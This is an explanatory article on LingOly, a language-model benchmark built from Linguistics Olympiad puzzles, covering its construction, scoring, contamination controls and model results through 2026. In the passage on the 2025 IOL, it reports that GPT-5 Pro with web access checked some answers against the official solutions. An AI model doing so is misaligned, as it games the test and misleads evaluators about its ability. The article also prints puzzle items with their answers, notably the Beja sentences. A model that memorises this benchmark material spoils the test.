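# LingOly: a benchmark of linguistic reasoning built from Linguistics Olympiad puzzles

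## What does LingOly test, and how is it built?

LingOly (also written LINGOLY) is a benchmark for large language models, a fixed set of questions with known answers used to compare them. Andrew Bean, Simeon Hellsten, Harry Mayne, Jabez Magomere, Ethan Chi, Ryan Chi, Scott Hale and Hannah Rose Kirk published it in 2024, in the datasets and benchmarks track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The questions come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO), a contest in which schoolchildren figure out how an unfamiliar language works from a few examples. Most of the languages have little written text, so a model can have learned little about them in training. LingOly tests whether the model can find a language's rules in the examples and apply them to new words and sentences.

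### Olympiad puzzles

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzles, which are older than the contests, to a workbook that Gleason published in 1955 and a first formal account by Zaliznjak in 1963. A setter picks a language that contestants almost certainly do not speak and gives just enough of it, often a dozen or so sentences with translations, for a careful reader to work out the rules. The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), the world contest for secondary school students, began in 2003 with 36 contestants from six countries and had 255 from 46 countries in 2026. UKLO is one of the national contests that select teams for it.

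Setters follow a principle that Sánchez and colleagues call self-sufficiency, which means a solver must be able to finish the puzzle without knowing any foreign language or advanced linguistics. Obscure languages help because hardly any contestant will have a head start. UKLO tells schools that its questions need no prior knowledge of language, linguistics or any other school subject. But some background helps. In *For admissions tutors*, a page for university staff, UKLO's organisers say that most of their outstanding performers already have a fairly deep feel for language structure from having learned a foreign language.

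Most UKLO puzzles take one of two formats. In a Rosetta Stone puzzle, the solver gets sentences paired with their translations and has to translate new ones. In a match-up puzzle, the translations are out of order, and the solver must work out which sentence goes with which before using them as examples. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites UKLO figures showing that 45% of UKLO puzzles are Rosetta Stone puzzles and 28% are match-ups.

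A Polish match-up from UKLO's 2015 paper, with six Polish sentences and their six English translations in scrambled order, shows the extra step. *Piotr* looks like Peter, who appears in only one English sentence, where he bought the sausage. The Polish sentence with *Piotr* shares the word *kiełbasę* with one other Polish sentence, and the only other English sentence with a sausage has a cat eating it. So *kot* is the cat, which settles the remaining sentence that begins with *kot*, and the rest follow in the same way. Garnham and Shareghi, in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, rate match-ups as the hardest of the common formats. The difference in difficulty may be small for practised solvers, though. Majmudar and colleagues turned Rosetta Stone puzzles into match-ups by shuffling the English side, and the two experienced high school students who tried both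 versions did equally well on each.

### One part of the Beja puzzle

The *LingOly* page of Inspect Evals, an open library of code for running benchmarks, has a complete puzzle from the dataset. Its language is Beja, which mainly nomadic groups speak in north-eastern Sudan. Garnham and Shareghi identify it as a question from Round 2 of the 2013 UKLO, the hardest level. The sheet has 19 Beja sentences with translations, and the first task is to put *uukaam ootak rhaabu* into English. Five of the 19 are enough to do most of the work:

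| Beja | English |
|---|---|
| uuyaas ookaam danbiil | The dog is collecting the camel |
| uutak tim'ari tamya | The man ate the food |
| ootak kanriifu | He can meet the man |
| oofaar rhita | She saw the flower |
| hataay tamaabu | He has eaten a horse |

"The man" appears twice, as *uutak* when he eats and as *ootak* when somebody meets him. The noun must therefore be *tak*, with the prefix *uu-* for "the" on the subject of the sentence and *oo-* for "the" on the object. The dog (*uuyaas*) and the flower (*oofaar*) fit that rule. Taking *oo-* off *ookaam* leaves *kaam*, camel, so "the camel" as subject is *uukaam* and "the man" as object is *ootak*.

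Only the verb is left to translate. *Rhita* is "saw", and another line on the sheet has *rhitni* for "sees", so *rh-* means "see". *Tamya* ("ate") and *tamaabu* ("has eaten") share *tam-*, so *-aabu* marks "has done". The sentence is "The camel has seen the man". The North American Computational Linguistics Open Competition (NACLO) set a version of the same puzzle, and its official solution gives the same answer.

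This requires no knowledge of Beja, but it does require several inferences that depend on one another. Other parts of the sheet are harder. For example, "the male calf" is *ilaga*, with *i-* where the rule above predicts *uu-*. UKLO explains in a walkthrough for beginners that *uu-* goes before one-syllable nouns and *i-* before longer ones. NACLO's solution lists 29 numbered observations about the language.

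### Why use olympiad puzzles

Most tests of machine reasoning use mathematics or code, where the rules come with the problem. In a linguistic puzzle, as Sánchez and colleagues point out, the solver has to discover the rules before reasoning with them. The prompt contains all the examples that define these rules. If a model gets the right answer and had not already learned the language, it must have inferred the rules.

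That condition explains the choice of rare languages. Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test items or material that gives the answers away. Using languages with few texts lowers this risk but does not eliminate it, and LingOly's languages vary a good deal in how much text they have. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, mention Ngkolmpu, with about a hundred speakers, and Wik-Mungkan, with 1,650, but also Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. UKLO's past papers and their solutions are also on the open web. LingOly therefore includes a control, the no-context baseline, which measures how well a model does without the examples. A 2025 successor, LingOly-TOO, goes further and respells the languages.

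Benchmark builders who use Olympiad papers also don't have to prove that the questions can be answered, because experts have checked them and students have sat them. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using the puzzles, which the contests have curated for people with no prior knowledge of the languages. In *PuzzLing Machines*, Şahin, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2020) write that setters design the tasks so that solvers have to find the rule and can't get the answer by simple analogy with the examples.

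LingOly also aims to test whether models can follow complex instructions. In a puzzle on Turkish, for example, the model must identify the two words in a list that break the pattern because they are loanwords, and then write translations that keep the dotted *i* distinct from the undotted *ı*. A model can fail such a task because it did not work out the grammar or because it did not follow the instructions, and a single score does not distinguish the two.

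Researchers had used olympiad puzzles before LingOly. For PuzzLing Machines, Şahin and colleagues took 96 puzzles in 81 languages from a database that NACLO's organisers maintain, and used the answer sheets to convert match-ups into translation tasks. The team behind modeLing, a dataset from early 2024 that Ethan Chi and Ryan Chi also worked on, wrote its own puzzles. Ramji and Ramji (2024) note in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* that these puzzles had therefore never appeared in an olympiad. A few months after LingOly, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) extracted 894 questions from the IOL papers of 2003 to 2023 for *Linguini*.

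PuzzLing Machines and modeLing contain only Rosetta Stone puzzles. LingOly covers more formats and also benefits from UKLO's catalogue, which labels each puzzle by topic, format, language family and difficulty, and usually records how well students did on it. Hellsten, one of LingOly's authors, helped build the current version of the catalogue.

### What is in the dataset

Descriptions of LingOly's size can be confusing because writers use "puzzle" and "problem" for different units. The dataset has 90 puzzles, each a whole exam sheet, out of the 220 that UKLO listed for 2010 to 2024. A puzzle contains one or more questions, and a question usually has several parts, each with its own answer. The Beja sheet, for example, is one puzzle with two questions, one for each direction of translation, and five parts in total. The dataset has 1,133 parts. This matches the archive of model answers on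 Stanford AIMS Lab's *LINGOLY* page, which lists 12,463 items for 11 models, or 1,133 for each.

Inspect Evals lists a third figure, 408 samples, where each sample is one prompt containing all the parts of a question. On average, a puzzle yields between four and five prompts and between twelve and thirteen scored answers. The choice of unit affects the result because averaging over prompts gives a question with one part as much weight as a question with ten, while averaging over parts weights each question by its number of parts.

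*LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of languages in LingOly at more than 90. There can be more languages than puzzles because some UKLO puzzles compare related languages. UKLO rarely repeats a language. Among 235 puzzles published up to 2025, Majmudar and colleagues found 206 languages, 186 of which occur only once. One LingOly puzzle uses Afrihili, an invented language that its creator meant for use across Africa.

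Besides Rosetta Stone and match-up puzzles, LingOly includes four less common formats, which UKLO's *More Information* page defines. In pattern puzzles, the solver gives further forms of words that follow a rule, or finds the words that break it, without translating. Monolingual puzzles provide text in the unknown language with almost no translation, and many depend on number words and arithmetic. Computational puzzles describe a logical system that the solver has to operate, and text puzzles present whole passages in different languages without lining up the sentences.

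UKLO sets papers at four levels, from Breakthrough for primary school pupils to Advanced for those in their last two years of school. The best Advanced entrants (the top 16, as of 2014) go on to Round 2, which decides who represents the UK at the IOL. Majmudar and Filatova counted LingOly's puzzles by level and topic. The school years in the table come from UKLO.

| Level | School years | Phonology | Semantics | Morphology | Numbers | Compounding | Syntax |
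|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 5–6 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Foundation | 7–9 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Intermediate | 10–11 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Advanced | 12–13 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Round 2 | selected from Advanced | 8 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

Phonology is the study of a language's sounds, semantics of meaning, morphology of how parts combine into grammatical words, and syntax of how words combine into sentences. In compounding puzzles, solvers work out what the parts of longer words mean. For example, they might deduce from the German words *Wörterbuch* (dictionary) and *Lehrbuch* (textbook) that *Buch* means "book".

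The entries add up to 184, about twice the number of puzzles, because many puzzles belong in more than one cell. A 2024 puzzle on Warlpiri appeared in both the Breakthrough and the Foundation papers and involves both morphology and phonology, so it counts four times. Morphology accounts for 69 entries and compounding for only five. Several cells hold a single puzzle, and a model's score in one of those cells is weak evidence of its ability on the topic.

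UKLO has a seventh topic, writing systems, which LingOly leaves out. Majmudar and Filatova found 41 such puzzles on UKLO's site. These puzzles rely on images of inscriptions and symbols, which do not fit LingOly's text-only format.

### The prompt and the scoring

Each prompt begins by introducing a problem sheet from a linguistics exam and instructing the model to answer only by reasoning about the information in the sheet. The full sheet follows, including a preamble about the language, the examples, and every question. The prompt then repeats one question and asks for answers to that question only. Including the full sheet each time matters because some questions build on earlier ones and can contain useful evidence about the language.

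The model must return its answers as JSON, a plain-text format in which each value has a label. For the first Beja question, the prompt provides the labels 1 to 3, each followed by empty quotation marks for the model to fill in. A program can then check the answers without a human marker.

LingOly scores by exact match, so an answer is correct only if it is identical to the official one after normalisation, an automatic clean-up of superficial differences. There is no partial credit. For example, in another part of the Beja sheet, the official answer for "The bridegroom is not eating" is *idooba katamya*. A solver who gets the noun, verb, negative and word order right but misses the rule about syllables will write *uudooba katamya* and score nothing.

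Human markers are more lenient. NACLO's scheme for the Beja puzzle gave some credit for translations with a few wrong word-parts and awarded up to seven of its 13 points for explaining the rules. LingOly scores only the final answers. Khouja and colleagues, who kept exact-match scoring for LingOly-TOO, defend it with a case from Ulwa, where *kahma* is "iguana" and "your iguana", said to several people, is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. It used the wrong possessive form and put it in the wrong place, but a measure based on shared letters would still have given it credit, mainly for copying *kahma* from the puzzle sheet.

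## How does it try to separate reasoning from memory, and does that work?

A model can get a LingOly answer right without working anything out from the examples. It may have seen the puzzle and its answers in training and repeat them (memorisation), or it may already know enough of the language to answer a puzzle it has never seen (language knowledge). Khouja and colleagues give the example of Welsh. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so even a new puzzle made of Welsh sentences and their translations is trivial for it.

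A model cannot have memorised the answers to an unpublished puzzle, but one trained on Welsh text can still draw on that training to solve a new Welsh puzzle. Using obscure languages reduces this advantage, but does not prevent a model from memorising the answer sheets that UKLO publishes online.

### The no-context difference

LingOly's control is to ask each question twice, once with the examples and once without them:

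no-context difference = score with the examples − score without the examples

For the Beja puzzle, the no-context prompt leaves out the 19 translated sentences but keeps the questions and the introduction, which describes Beja as distantly related to Arabic, Hebrew and Ancient Egyptian. The model still has to translate *uukaam ootak rhaabu*, but nothing in the prompt links *kaam* to camels or *rh-* to seeing. If it answers "The camel has seen the man" anyway, it is relying on either prior exposure to Beja or a memorized answer.

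Inspect Evals ran both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2025. The model scored 0.417 with the examples and 0.136, about a third as much, without them, so the no-context difference is 0.281. The baseline can also vary considerably between set-ups, since the original LingOly paper reported 0.251 for the same model.

### What the subtraction misses

Parts that the model gets right both with and without the examples cancel out, so the difference is the share it gets right only with the examples minus the share it gets right only without them. Treating this difference as a measure of reasoning assumes that the model reasoned its way to every answer it got right only with the examples and to none of those it got right both times, but either assumption can be wrong.

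Suppose a model has learned from a word list that *kaam* means "camel" and *tak* means "man", but knows no Beja grammar. Without the examples, it gets the sentence wrong, because exact match requires the whole translation to be correct. With the examples, it only has to work out the verb and the prefixes, and it gets the sentence right. The subtraction therefore counts the whole answer as reasoning, although the model already knew two of the three words.

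The opposite error affects languages that a model knows well. A model that is fluent in Welsh might be able to solve a Welsh puzzle by reasoning from the examples, but it gets no credit for this because it answers correctly with or without them. The difference between the two scores can never exceed one minus the no-context score, so its maximum falls as models learn more languages.

The no-context baseline also includes lucky guesses. When Khouja and colleagues broke down no-context scores by type of answer, GPT-4o got 62% of yes/no parts right, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Yes/no parts are only 0.6% of the total, but answers consisting of a digit make up another 14%, and GPT-4o got 16% of those right and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 19%. Subtracting these correct answers makes sense if the model would also have guessed when given the examples, but it removes deserved credit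 if the model would have used the examples to solve the part.

Newer models show the same pattern. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried the no-context method on 53 of UKLO's Rosetta Stone puzzles in *Load-Bearing Context*. Without the examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.270, GPT-5.4 scored 0.173 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.151. With the examples, they scored 0.747, 0.433 and 0.397 on the puzzles they attempted. The models were instructed to write "N/A" when the prompt did not contain enough information, but Gemini never did so on the no-context puzzles.

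Majmudar and Filatova argue that removing all the examples cannot show where the remaining correct answers come from. They instead delete one example from a sheet, choosing the one for which the most questions depend on a word found in no other example. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient language of India, the word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one of the six examples, and two questions need it. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 have at least one example like this.

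Average scores barely changed after the deletion. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.433 to 0.415, and only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. One deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so the average would not change much anyway. Majmudar and Filatova asked Gemini to judge whether each altered puzzle still supported the original answers. On 21 puzzles, Gemini judged that an altered version no longer did, but scored at least as well on that version as on the original. Its score stayed at 0.86 on Turkish, 1.00 on Welsh and 0.36 on Beja, and rose from 0.70 to 0.90 on Cherokee.

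Memory may explain these results, but there are other possible explanations. The Beja word *ootak* occurs in only one of the 19 sentences, so by this count, removing that sentence makes the first translation impossible. Yet a good solver could reconstruct the word from its subject form, *uutak*, and the prefixes in other sentences. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their count ignores the parts of words. Fourteen of the 21 cases are ties, and a tie can also mean that the model failed the affected questions both times. Gemini, for example, scored zero on Saisiyat before and after. Majmudar and Filatova ran each version only once, so chance could account for some of the seven improvements.

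### Respelling the languages

LingOly-TOO is designed to make a model's prior knowledge of a language useless, whereas LingOly estimates that knowledge and subtracts it. The team behind LingOly-TOO, which includes Bean, Hellsten and Mayne from LingOly, took 82 of LingOly's puzzles, replaced each language's name with "Language X", removed background that might identify it, and respelled the language in up to six ways. The resulting benchmark has 6,995 parts, including 1,005 in the original spelling. A model is very unlikely to have seen a respelled puzzle in training, but the steps to the solution are the same as in the original.

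The letters cannot trade places at random, because many puzzles depend on how sounds are related. In Turkish, a suffix meaning "without" changes its vowel to match the last vowel before it, a pattern called vowel harmony:

| Last vowel before the suffix | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | isimsiz, "nameless" |
| o or u | -suz | sonsuz, "endless" |
| ö or ü | -süz | sütsüz, "without milk" |
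| a or ı | -sız | parasız, "without money" |

The two vowels in each row go together because speakers make them with the same lip rounding and with the tongue in the same half of the mouth, front or back. The puzzle's pronunciation notes help solvers notice this. If a respelling swapped *i* and *u* and left the other vowels alone, words with *o* would take *-siz* and words with *e* would take *-suz*. The pattern would still be regular, but the pronunciation notes would no longer explain it, and a solver could not predict the suffix for a vowel missing from the examples.

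The rules for this puzzle therefore replace vowels in pairs. In a version that Inspect Evals reproduces, *sonsuz* becomes *pölpüb* and *parasız* becomes *semepib*. The pair *o* and *u* becomes *ö* and *ü*, and the pair *a* and *ı* becomes *e* and *i*, which preserves the vowel harmony.

Every puzzle needed its own respelling rules. Tadaksahak, for instance, forms certain verbs with one of four hissing consonants, so these are swapped only with one another. Some words keep their spelling because they are legitimate clues. Many UKLO contestants got started on a puzzle in Taa by guessing that *bòkòsè* was a loanword meaning "box", and respelling it would have hidden that clue. Two IOL medallists checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that they could still be solved by the same reasoning.

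### What respelling does to the scores

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Khouja and colleagues report results for 15 models and model settings. The best score falls from about 0.59 with the original spelling to 0.48, achieved by GPT-5, on the respelled puzzles. GPT-5 scores 0.81 on the respelled puzzles at the easiest level, Breakthrough, but only 0.31 in Round 2. Models do much better when they work through intermediate steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 0.44 with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off.

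These scores are not directly comparable with LingOly's. LingOly-TOO averages the parts within each question, then the questions within each puzzle, and finally the puzzles, so a short puzzle counts as much as a long one.

The team also calculated a stricter score that takes each question's worst result across all its spellings. GPT-5 gets 0.29 on this measure. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because any solver that makes occasional mistakes will have a worst result below its average. But some respelled versions of the Tadaksahak and Navajo puzzles raised scores.

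Khouja and colleagues then repeated the no-context test on puzzles in the original spelling and on respelled ones. Without examples, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.08 in the original spelling to 0.02 after respelling, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.05 to 0.03. When digits, single letters and yes/no answers were excluded because they are easier to guess, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.07 to 0.01. In the original spelling, GPT-4o had translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without any Welsh examples. Respelling removes nearly all such answers.

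GPT-4o loses more than that when the examples are present. Its score drops from 0.314 on the original puzzles to 0.156 on the respelled ones, according to the LingOly-TOO leaderboard figures that Inspect Evals quotes. Subtracting the no-context scores leaves about 0.23 and 0.14. If the no-context difference measured only reasoning, these two numbers should be about equal, since both versions need the same reasoning. The gap of roughly 0.1 suggests either that GPT-4o's knowledge of the languages helped it use the examples, or that the respelled puzzles are harder for some other reason.

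Memorisation could also contribute to the gap, so the team tested four models on five puzzles from UKLO's 2025 papers before they appeared online:

| Model | Original spelling | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode on | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four models did worse on the respelled versions, even though none of them can have memorised the answers. This shows that scores can drop without memorisation, but five puzzles are too few to say how large the effect is.

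How much language knowledge helps seems to depend on the language. The average loss from respelling was 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 0.57 for the Italian one. At the Advanced and Round 2 levels, Khouja and colleagues found that losses grew with the number of people who speak the language, which they used as a rough measure of how much text models had seen. They suggest that a model guesses when it cannot work out a hard puzzle, and that it guesses better in a language it knows. Models may have little such knowledge of languages with very few speakers. In 2026, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background from unpublished IOL problems but kept the spelling of the words, and found no significant average drop in scores.

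### Are respelled puzzles just harder?

Unfamiliar spelling might make a puzzle harder even for a solver who doesn't know the language. If so, the drop in scores would overstate how much models rely on prior knowledge of the language.

One reason to suspect this is that language models read text in chunks called tokens, which correspond to letter sequences common in ordinary writing, so a respelled word may split into unhelpful chunks. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between the letters of the puzzle language or by making the model read each letter as a separate token.

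| How the model reads the puzzle language | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Neither change improved the score on respelled puzzles, so bad chunking is probably not the main cause of the drop. The gap between original and respelled puzzles shrank mostly because Aya got worse at the originals. The test is limited because Aya scored below 0.09 throughout, and a stronger model might behave differently.

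The team ran a randomised trial with 172 adults who spoke only English to test whether respelling affects people. Each participant had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy puzzles, in its original or respelled version. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. Hardly any of this drop can come from knowledge of the languages, which included Warlpiri, Kabyle and Amele. English may have helped a little with Umbrian, an ancient relative of Latin, because that puzzle also included Latin words such as *populum*.

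The estimate is uncertain. Only half of the participants did better than random guessing, and scores on two of the six puzzles went up after respelling. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.041, and another, which adjusted for how many people received each puzzle, gave 0.059. Khouja and colleagues think the unfamiliar spelling may have discouraged people. Participants with respelled puzzles spent somewhat less time on them, though this difference could also be due to chance.

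On the same six puzzles, reasoning models lost 5.8 points, almost exactly as much as the human participants. The average loss across all models was larger, but the paper gives it as 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix. Since the human participants did not know the languages, the reasoning models' similar drop on these puzzles is not good evidence that the models were relying on knowledge of them.

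The trial also makes the main result harder to interpret. The best models' drop from 0.59 to 0.48 is about twice the human drop in percentage points, but people lost a larger share of their original score, about 26% compared with 19% for the models. Neither comparison is very reliable, because the participants saw only six puzzles and many scored close to zero. Khouja and colleagues caution against attributing the whole drop to earlier exposure to the languages.

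The trial does not explain away the no-context results, because that test includes no examples that a strange spelling could obscure. It also has little bearing on the larger losses in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. The team chose easy puzzles so that novices would have a chance, and it avoided languages for which Google Translate would have been useful. The trial therefore included no hard puzzles in widely spoken languages, where the evidence that models rely on language knowledge is strongest.

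## How well did models do in 2024, and how well do they do now?

Bean and colleagues tested eleven models on LingOly in 2024. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, got 38.7% of the answers right on the harder problems. Its no-context baseline, the score without the examples, was 24.7 percentage points lower, at about 14%. Large closed models usually did better than open models, which anyone can download. Scores also tended to be higher for languages with more text available.

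### A closer look at the 2024 scores

GPT-4o, which came second, scored 0.376 in the original tests and 0.417 when Inspect Evals reran it in June 2025. Inspect Evals warns that its scores will not match the published ones exactly, because it calls the models differently and the models' answers vary from run to run. The gap was similar on LingOly-TOO, where its GPT-4o scores were also about 0.04 above the official ones.

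The same page lists GPT-4o's original no-context score as 0.251, but that is probably the difference between its scores with and without context, entered in the wrong column. Subtracting it from 0.376 gives a no-context score of 0.125, close to the rerun's 0.136 and to the roughly 14% that Claude 3 Opus scored on the harder problems. If so, the two set-ups gave similar results for how much GPT-4o could answer without the examples.

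In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) analysed ten models' scores on 64 Rosetta Stone puzzles, 23 of them from LingOly, to find out what made the puzzles hard for models of that generation. They started with 45 LingOly puzzles but dropped 22 after checking what models answered without the examples. Two former olympiad contestants then labelled each puzzle with the grammatical features a solver has to discover.

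Every model did worse on puzzles with more morphology. All of them fully solved a puzzle on Engenni, a Niger-Congo language, that required no word-building. In Bangime, a language of Mali, one affix marks person, and most models solved everything except the problem that needed it. Ayutla Mixe verbs express a lot of information, and no model solved more than one question in that puzzle. Models also did better when the puzzle language's grammar was similar to English, and when they translated into English rather than out of it.

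These are correlations, and puzzles with a lot of morphology may also be harder for other reasons. But when Choudhary and colleagues marked the boundaries between the parts of words and changed nothing else, the better models' scores rose. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from dividing up the words.

Prompting could also raise scores. Ramji and Ramji told a model to identify the puzzle language's family, choose related languages that the model knew better, and write example translations in them. For a Montenegrin puzzle, it might write examples in Croatian. The model then solved the puzzle using these examples and the puzzle's own. On modeLing, this raised GPT-4o's best score from 59% to 67%, and on LingOly, GPT-4o improved at every difficulty level and in every puzzle format. However, the method relies on knowledge of related languages, and the puzzles are supposed to be solvable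 without it.

### Comparing o1 with students

Majmudar and Filatova tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on LingOly and compared its scores with those of Claude 3 Opus and the average marks of UKLO entrants. The table gives their percentages for the two hardest levels.

| Topic | Advanced: students | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | Round 2: students | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
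| Phonology | 45 | 58 | 68 | 37 | 25 | 31 |
| Semantics | 31 | 26 | 53 | 33 | 42 | 58 |
| Morphology | 48 | 50 | 67 | 44 | 25 | 49 |
| Numbers | 18 | 8 | 26 | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| Compounding | 32 | 42 | 65 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| Syntax | 42 | 59 | 66 | 47 | 30 | 51 |

Across all five levels, o1 beat Claude 3 Opus in 20 of the 23 combinations of topic and level where both have a score. It beat the students in 25 of 28, often by a wide margin on the easier papers. In Breakthrough syntax, for example, it scored 98% against the students' 46%.

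In Majmudar and Filatova's results, o1 scored below human students in three cases, although the paper concludes that reasoning models such as o1 outperform humans on all six topics, whatever the difficulty. In Round 2, o1 scored 31% on phonology against the students' 37%, and 2% on compounding against their 16%. It also scored zero on Intermediate number puzzles, where students averaged 22%. The compounding result comes from only two puzzles and the numbers result from one, but the phonology result comes from eight.

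The human and model percentages also measure different things. UKLO's markers can give partial credit, while exact match gives none, which disadvantages the models. But o1 had already learned many of the languages in training. It got perfect scores on 19 puzzles, mostly in well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, and only one of the 19 was from Round 2. On the Round 2 puzzle about Afrihili, the invented language with few texts, students averaged 89%, while o1 scored 48% and Claude 3 Opus 31%.

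On five match-up puzzles, including those on Maonan, Wik-Mungkan and Ngkolmpu, o1 just listed its answers in alphabetical or numerical order. Majmudar and Filatova gave it zero on these, even where an answer happened to be right.

They also gave the models images of 31 of the writing-system puzzles that LingOly leaves out. o1 beat the students at the two easiest levels but lost at the other three, scoring 24.5% against the students' 45.2% in Round 2. In a puzzle on the Georgian alphabet, solvers had to spell the country's name letter by letter as *Sakartvelo*. GPT-4o did so, while o1 wrote "Georgia", which is a correct translation but does not follow from the examples.

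No score on the full LingOly benchmark appears to have been published for a leading model newer than o1, though Inspect Evals lists 0.172 for phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. The nearest substitute is LingOly-TOO, which includes puzzles in their original spelling. Khouja and colleagues report that the best reasoning models scored about 0.59 on those puzzles. That is nearly twice GPT-4o's score on the same puzzles, so newer models would probably do much better on LingOly than those of 2024.

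### From UKLO to the international contest

Models did worse on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL). In 2024, Sánchez and colleagues found that the best closed model scored 24.05% on Linguini, a benchmark of past IOL questions, and the best open model scored 8.84%. Garnham and Shareghi note that IOL gold medallists usually score between 65% and 90%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27% on LingOly-TOO's Round 2 puzzles. They add that the comparison is rough because human contestants can earn partial credit.

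Models scored poorly partly because their answers were inconsistent. Garnham and Shareghi ran models 32 times on each question in a respelled set of puzzles and took the most common answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 23.4% to 31.2% and DeepSeek R1's from 29.9% to 35.5%. For many other questions, the right answer appeared among the 32 attempts but was not the most common. Asking another copy of the model to choose the best answer worked less well than taking the most common one, apparently because that copy had to solve the puzzle itself.

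Soon after the 2025 IOL, a PhD student who blogs as yongzx tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on two parts of that year's Team Contest problem (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*). The task was to match forms in Camling, a language from Nepal, with their meanings. Without web access, GPT-5 Pro got 8 of 98 questions right. With web access it did far better, but it looked up tables of Camling grammar and reported checking some answers against the official solutions.

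Yongzx concluded that GPT-5 Pro had no chance of a gold medal and probably none of a bronze. The test isn't enough to establish that, because it used the team problem, which four students work on together, and individual medals depend on a different set of five problems. GPT-5 Pro also had to read the puzzle from screenshots, but it had completely solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems from screenshots too.

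### A gold-medal score in 2026

The IOL-AI Challenge in the summer of 2026 was a much better test. Sánchez and colleagues gave models the five problems of the 2026 Individual Contest, which human contestants have six hours to solve. Members of the IOL's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems and kept them secret until the contest, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The languages were Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo.

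Jury members then graded five AI systems with the marking schemes they had used for the students, without knowing which model had produced which paper. At least two jurors marked each problem separately and resolved any disagreements. They gave marks for explaining the rules as well as for the answers.

| System | Jury score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
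| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winner of the restricted competition | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Eleventh place in the restricted competition | 2.5 | 14.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have earned it a gold medal and fourth place among the 255 contestants. The lowest gold medallist had 70 points, and the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* page lists only 14 gold medals. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the silver threshold of 58.4. The other three systems fell well short of the 35.3 needed for an honourable mention.

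### Jury marks and automatic scores

The automatic score combines exact match with chrF, a measure that gives partial credit for shared sequences of letters. It ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury. That is only modest evidence that it ranks systems well, because no two of them were close in ability.

The automatic measure gave the three weaker systems 12 to 14 points more than the jury did. It credited partly correct strings and ignored the systems' explanations, which were often poor. The two strongest models scored about four points higher with the jury, which rewarded correct rules even when the final answer was wrong.

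On exact match, the measure LingOly uses, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 45.0, 11 and 15 points below their jury marks. The gap is partly because the jury also gave marks for explanations and gave harder tasks more weight. Both models won medals on their jury marks, but neither would have reached a medal threshold on its exact-match score.

The models' explanations revealed weaknesses that their answers alone would not have. In several tasks on Yélî Dnye, Gemini explained the words for certain objects as doubled colour words. When asked in a later task how the colour words were formed, it correctly explained that some come from doubling and others from comparisons. Requesting a separate explanation for each task may have encouraged such contradictions. But even the strongest models missed some broad patterns. For example, none of them isolated the *-a-* that marks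 the non-recent past in Komnzo.

Models tended to do worse on the items that students found hard. Across all items in the marking schemes, the correlation between students' and models' success rates was 0.57.

### How far the result extends

Claude's lead over other models may be partly luck. Five problems are a small sample, and Sánchez and colleagues sent Claude and Gemini to the jury because those two models had the best automatic scores on the same problems. On Linguini, Claude Opus 4.8 trailed, scoring 43.7 on the combined automatic measure against 51.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.8 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

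Claude's lead also depended on how badly formatted answers were treated. Removing stray labels and similar errors raised Claude's automatic score on the 2026 problems from 61.0 to 75.1 but left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 52.2. None of this changes the jury's mark for Claude. The organisers did not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because using it requires letting Anthropic retain the data. The 2026 result may therefore understate what the best models could do.

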